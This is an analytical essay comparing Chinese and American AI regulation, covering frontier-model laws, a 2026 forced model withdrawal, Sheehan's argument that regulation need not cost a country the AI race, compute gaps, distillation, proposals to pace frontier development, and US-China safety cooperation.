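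SB 53 is still a light law in many ways. Each company writes its own plan, no official has to approve a model, and models don't have to reach a set score. A large developer would probably find it easier to comply with than China's filing process, in which the government checks whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers before the public can use it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish how it handles the worst dangers and then to follow what it published.

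New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also covers frontier developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's laws restricting AI in therapy and hiring are closer to China's narrow service rules.

Federal politicians have tried to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress or the courts could still displace SB 53, so it is less secure than a national law would be.

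### Two withdrawn models

On 12 June 2026, nine days after Sheehan's article appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

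That weakens Sheehan's comparison for the present, at least for the few companies that build frontier models, but not his historical claim, which concerns the four years before June. The CAC's best-known case against a large company, ByteDance, ended in warnings, corrections and penalties for staff, while the Commerce Department took a leading developer's best models off the market for nearly three weeks. Chinese developers can also look up the pass mark and prepare for the test, whereas Sheehan noted that the mechanics of the American testing programme were still unclear when Trump signed the order. A company planning a launch may well prefer China's tedious test to the risk of an unpredictable American veto.

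His comparison still holds for everyone else. The Chinese system covers well over a thousand services, most of them far from the frontier, and the June events did not affect their American equivalents.

The withdrawal is also awkward for the race argument. Trump cancelled a voluntary testing programme because it might endanger the American lead, and less than a month later his own administration did far more to disrupt one of the companies responsible for that lead.

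| Measure | China | United States | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding national AI rules | More than half a dozen | No general law, a few narrow ones | China |
| Duties before release | Compulsory filing for most public chatbots | Voluntary federal testing, with one forced withdrawal; published reports in California | China, though less clearly for frontier models |
| Control of content | Extensive, including political speech | Very limited | China |
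| Duties on catastrophic risk | Almost entirely guidance | Binding in California, and in New York from 2027 | United States |
| Enforcement | Frequent, often with modest penalties | Rarer, but severe in June 2026 | Depends on whether frequency or severity counts |

### Censored chatbots and unlimited training

One state could censor every chatbot but put no limit on training, while its neighbour lets chatbots say anything but requires a licence for any training run above a certain size. A start-up with a homework chatbot would find the first state far stricter. A laboratory that wants to train the world's most capable model and use it only for its own research would face no obstacle in the first state, but might never get a licence in the second.

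Which country regulates AI more depends on the company or risk in question. An overall comparison also requires deciding how much each kind of rule matters, as it would between a country with strict food laws and no speed limits and one with the opposite. Someone worried about the cost of regulation to ordinary businesses would name the first, and someone worried about loss of control would name the second.

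China resembles the first state fairly closely, apart from its checks on training data. The United States does not match the second, since neither SB 53 nor the June order caps the size or speed of a training run. California goes further than China in requiring some reporting on models that never reach the public. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies of the kind Anthropic advocates. Chinese standards do, however, let developers commission outside safety assessments.

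The full headline of Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* adds that "China already has them". China does have rules on chatbots, labels and training data, but no binding rule requires a developer to train its next model more slowly.

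## Does China's progress show that regulation does not lose the race?

Sheehan published his case against the race argument on 3 June 2026, the day after Trump signed the testing order. It has five steps.

1. From 2022 China had the heaviest AI rules in the world.
2. Over the same years its companies largely caught up with American ones.
3. A country can therefore regulate AI and stay competitive.
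4. The American proposals under serious consideration are much lighter than China's rules.
5. They need not cost the United States its lead.

When the Interim Measures took effect in mid-2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. But by early 2025, DeepSeek's progress had alarmed investors so much that American technology stocks lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value. Sheehan writes that regulation did not cause this catch-up, and he advises Washington against simply imitating Beijing. He also accepts that some proposed rules would burden companies with paperwork without making anyone safer.

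He attributes China's progress mainly to talent, capital and computing power, and thinks policy matters little by comparison. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies like Alibaba have the engineers to build at scale. He also credits China's narrow rules, which officials revised often. Regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022. They learned a great deal from years of designing tests and reviewing the results, which made enforcement more reasonable.

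If talent and capital matter far more than policy, China's progress is mostly evidence about its talent and capital. It still supports step 3, the claim that regulation and competitiveness can coexist. Step 5 needs stronger evidence, because rules that let a fast-growing follower keep gaining ground might still slow a leader enough to lose its lead.

### The size of the gap

Step 2 was already weakening when Sheehan wrote it. He acknowledged that American companies had regained some of their advantage over the previous year, and gave the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. By December 2026, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62, and the best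 Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth.

Some of that gap comes from a change in the test. In late October Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research and more private questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version. Qi Ruifeng thinks the new test is better because it measures whether a model can do long and difficult work. Earlier in October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Such percentages depend heavily on the test, since all good models score near the top on easy questions.

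Estimates of the gap in months agree more closely. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The following month, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. So Chinese companies have "largely caught up" only in the sense that they came within a few months of the lead.

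The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centers. They identified cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with chip sales to estimate the site's computing capacity. They estimated that it was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

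Comparing single sites can mislead, because a country might spread its chips over many smaller ones. But Wang's figure for the two countries as a whole is also lopsided, at about seven to one. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% of Nvidia's total computing power and doubt that it can catch up by 2030.

In both analyses, Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's weakness to US export controls. Those controls are separate from China's own AI rules, so the wider American lead of late 2026 doesn't show that Chinese regulation failed. The earlier catch-up didn't show that the regulation was harmless either.

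### What the rules cost Chinese companies

The rules held some companies back at first. Sheehan reports that some waited several months to learn whether regulators would let them launch, while others looked at the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial applications.

The wait held back products more than research. The effect of the departures is harder to assess, because nobody can say what the companies that left would have built. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among those that stayed.

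Approvals sped up in 2024. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that companies filed 238 generative AI services that year, up from 64 in 2023. But the Interim Measures applied for only the last four and a half months of 2023. If all 64 filings fell in that period, the monthly rate rose only from about 14 to about 20. Singer and Sheehan read the increase as a sign that officials had become more confident of controlling what chatbots produce.

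Investors' caution may have hurt Chinese AI companies more than the waiting did. China's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 included a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba and the last-minute suspension of Ant Group's stock market listing. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) writes that such erratic policy unnerved investors and deterred people from entering the consumer technology business. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, as DeepSeek was becoming famous. Singer and Sheehan list regulatory scrutiny among the reasons, along with slow growth and geopolitical uncertainty. Most of this has little to do with filings or labels, but American investors who worry about regulation probably worry about erratic policy too.

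China's controls also shielded its developers from their strongest foreign rival, a benefit that American rules would not bring to American companies. By February 2023, Zhang notes, the authorities had forbidden Tencent and Ant Group to integrate ChatGPT into their platforms. That summer Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Building up a home market without that competition may have let Chinese developers regain some of what they lost to the filing process. If so, the same duties would be more burdensome in an open market than China's experience suggests.

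### A China without the rules

The delay caused by China's AI rules is hard to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese models start 12 months behind American ones and end up 4 months behind. Without the rules, they would still have ended up 4 months behind if the rules caused no delay, but 1 month behind if the rules slowed them by three months. The observed gap is 4 months in both cases, so researchers can't tell from it whether the rules slowed progress.

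Very high estimates of how much the rules delayed China are somewhat harder to defend. In this example, talent, engineering and everything else made up eight months plus whatever delay the rules caused. If the rules caused a year's delay, those other factors must have produced 20 months of gains, which would need explaining. But a three-month delay is entirely plausible, and it would matter a good deal to the United States because it is half of a six-month lead.

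A better test would compare the pace of Chinese companies that needed filings with that of similar companies that did not, or one company's pace before and after August 2023. The second comparison would be unreliable, because the Interim Measures took effect during the rush of money and talent into generative AI that followed ChatGPT. Sheehan's evidence therefore refutes a strong version of the race argument, in which heavy regulation is enough to ruin a country's AI industry, but not a weaker version in which each rule slows the industry a little.

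### Loosening when behind

Beijing has at times acted as if it accepted the race argument. Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras and find that the party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak.

| Era | How Beijing saw its position | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up, with a growing economy | Invested heavily and regulated little |
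| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, especially in facial recognition | Punished technology companies and wrote the first algorithm rules |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Softened the generative AI rules and delayed a general AI law |
| Crossroads, since early 2025 | Strong again after DeepSeek, but the economy still weak | Required labels and tightened control over DeepSeek |

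Race advocates can point out that most of the progress Sheehan cites came in the Catch-Up Era, when the government was making concessions. Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese legal scholar, summed up the mood of the time in the title of an analysis, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

One good reply is that the final text, though softer than the draft, still added new duties for companies, and Singer and Sheehan call the standards that followed "highly burdensome". Another is that the loosening shows what officials believed about the drawbacks of regulation, and they could have been wrong. Officials also had other reasons to loosen the rules. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent the next summer. Singer and Sheehan also suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because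 a bad answer reaches one user while a viral post reaches millions.

The pattern is also an odd precedent for American opponents of regulation, because Beijing loosened its rules when it was behind, and the United States is ahead. When Beijing has been ahead, it has usually felt able to impose controls.

### Are the rules lenient?

Angela Huyue Zhang objects to step 1. She argues that China's AI rules are strategically lenient, offer the public little protection, and may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys from them, so it has little desire to regulate them strictly. Zhang draws on the idea of law's "expressive power", developed by the legal scholar Richard McAdams, which holds that a law can influence people by conveying information and helping them coordinate, apart from any penalty.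 She thinks industry learned from the Chinese rules that the government wanted growth, and that the rules helped ministries, companies and local governments work towards it.

If she is right, Sheehan's argument is much weaker. Her account could even support the race argument, since she treats leniency as a competitive advantage. But she does not recommend leniency, and she warns that rules that lag behind the technology could lead to accidents and even disasters.

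Zhang was writing in early 2024, before the labelling rules, the companion chatbot rules and the enforcement campaigns of 2026. Even then she described China as the only country to require a licence before launching such services, so calling its rules lenient needs some qualification. Much of her disagreement with Sheehan arises because he looks at how much work the rules make for companies, while she looks at how well they protect the public. Thousands of test questions about politics, for example, can be expensive for a developer without helping a user whose data has leaked.

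Her prediction is less comforting for companies. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* describes the cycle she sees in Chinese technology policy, in which the government gives companies room to grow, suddenly becomes strict, and then relaxes again. Alibaba and Tencent went through it before and after 2020. A company planning for ten years would have to weigh today's leniency against the risk of another crackdown.

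### Following and leading

A follower can study the leader's published work and avoid its dead ends. It can also train its models on the answers of the leader's models, a technique called distillation. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* that federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but the analysts she cites say this is not the only explanation. Chinese labs have also become very efficient with the chips they have. Qi Ruifeng also credits them with better algorithms, model designs and training methods.

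To the extent that Chinese companies did copy, their record is a poor guide for the United States. A company that spends three months on a filing can make up some of that time by learning from what its rivals released in the meantime, but OpenAI and Anthropic have nobody ahead of them to learn from.

But this objection to Sheehan also weakens the race argument. If Chinese progress depends on American models, slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less to copy. They could still catch up, but to overtake they would have to do the original work themselves. The committee's finding can't show both that China is dangerously close to overtaking and that it relies mostly on American research.

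### What pacing might cost

Step 4 compares Chinese filings with American proposals as they stood in June. Since then, heads of US labs have called for pacing AI development. China's service rules provide almost no evidence of how much that would set the US back in the race, so estimates have to be based on other evidence.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether its effect on national security would be acceptable. One method he considers is capping the computing power that labs use for frontier research while they continue to deploy AI. He puts the US advantage over China in computing power at nine to one overall, and at about 3.5 to one between a leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart.

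More computing power speeds up research, but not in proportion, because researchers can't run every step in parallel. Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally capable, which is close to the square root of 3.5 (about 1.87). By the same rule, a US lab that halved its research computing would still have 1.75 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. It would work about 1.3 times as fast, so it could slow down considerably and still extend its lead.

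Pacing might also save some time. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that a slower pace would give labs time to protect their models from theft.

The estimate depends on America's advantage in chips lasting, and Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed or China pooled its computing power. It also leaves out distillation, which would let a Chinese lab advance faster than its own research allows. Even so, the estimate is more relevant to pacing than anything in the Chinese regulatory record. It is optimistic because of America's chips, so an American who accepted it would not need to show that China's rules were heavy.

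### Would China slow down too?

Amodei set out his proposal for pacing on 12 September 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that America's ability to slow down depends on its lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. To preserve that lead, he asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese distillation.

Within days a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times called it a "Cold War script". State media argued that Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back and then use the lead to write global safety rules without China. On its face, this response strongly supports the view that Beijing will not accept comparable limits.

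Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue instead that most of the official criticism concerned how Amodei and others talk about China, and that little of it addressed pacing itself. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had said that safety might require a slowdown. The Chinese press covered some of these statements, but the government did not respond. That earlier silence supports their reading, though Amodei's essay also made pacing a much bigger story than it had been in July.

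Sheehan and Zhuang found skepticism rather than rejection among Chinese technology and policy experts. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. Private conversations are hard to check, and the people in them may have little say over government decisions. Sheehan and Zhuang themselves write that the Chinese expert community is "in no way embracing pacing".

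China's earlier record on AI safety is mixed. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the US delegation included technical experts who wanted to talk about safety, while the Chinese delegation was made up more of diplomats with other priorities, and the talks stalled. But around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough, 16 companies announced domestic safety commitments much like those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul the year before.

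Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, are more suspicious of Chinese talk about safety. They argue that Beijing has treated model safety primarily as a matter of regime security. One safety benchmark from a government think tank, for example, has a category for "sensitive politics" that includes territorial sovereignty. They see China's global AI initiatives since 2023 as a way to win over developing countries and spread standards that favour Chinese exporters, whether or not much safety work follows. If they are right, a Chinese diplomat's speech about shared risks is poor evidence that Beijing would limit its own labs. They still want Washington to help write international rules, because otherwise American companies may have to sell abroad under rules that China shaped.

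In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes a more modest step than a joint slowdown, called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would also share warnings about new threats and methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or evading human control. Some test methods could also help a rival build the abilities they test for, so Sheehan would have the countries share only those that add far more to safety than to capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably qualify.

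The exchanges would also let officials judge how well the other side understands a risk. Sheehan doesn't expect them to trust each other's promises, but thinks a long technical discussion often shows who has done serious work. He opposes trading safety measures for looser chip controls, since a government that adopts such measures only to win a concession is unlikely to carry them out well.

Sheehan also concedes that enforceable, binding agreements are "probably not possible right now", which is close to what race advocates say about China. He avoids their conclusion by choosing measures that are worth taking alone. Testing whether a model can help people misuse pathogens protects Americans even if no Chinese lab does the same. A slowdown long enough to use up the American lead is harder to justify in this way, unless racing ahead is more dangerous than losing the lead. Sheehan accepts that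 parallel safety may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.
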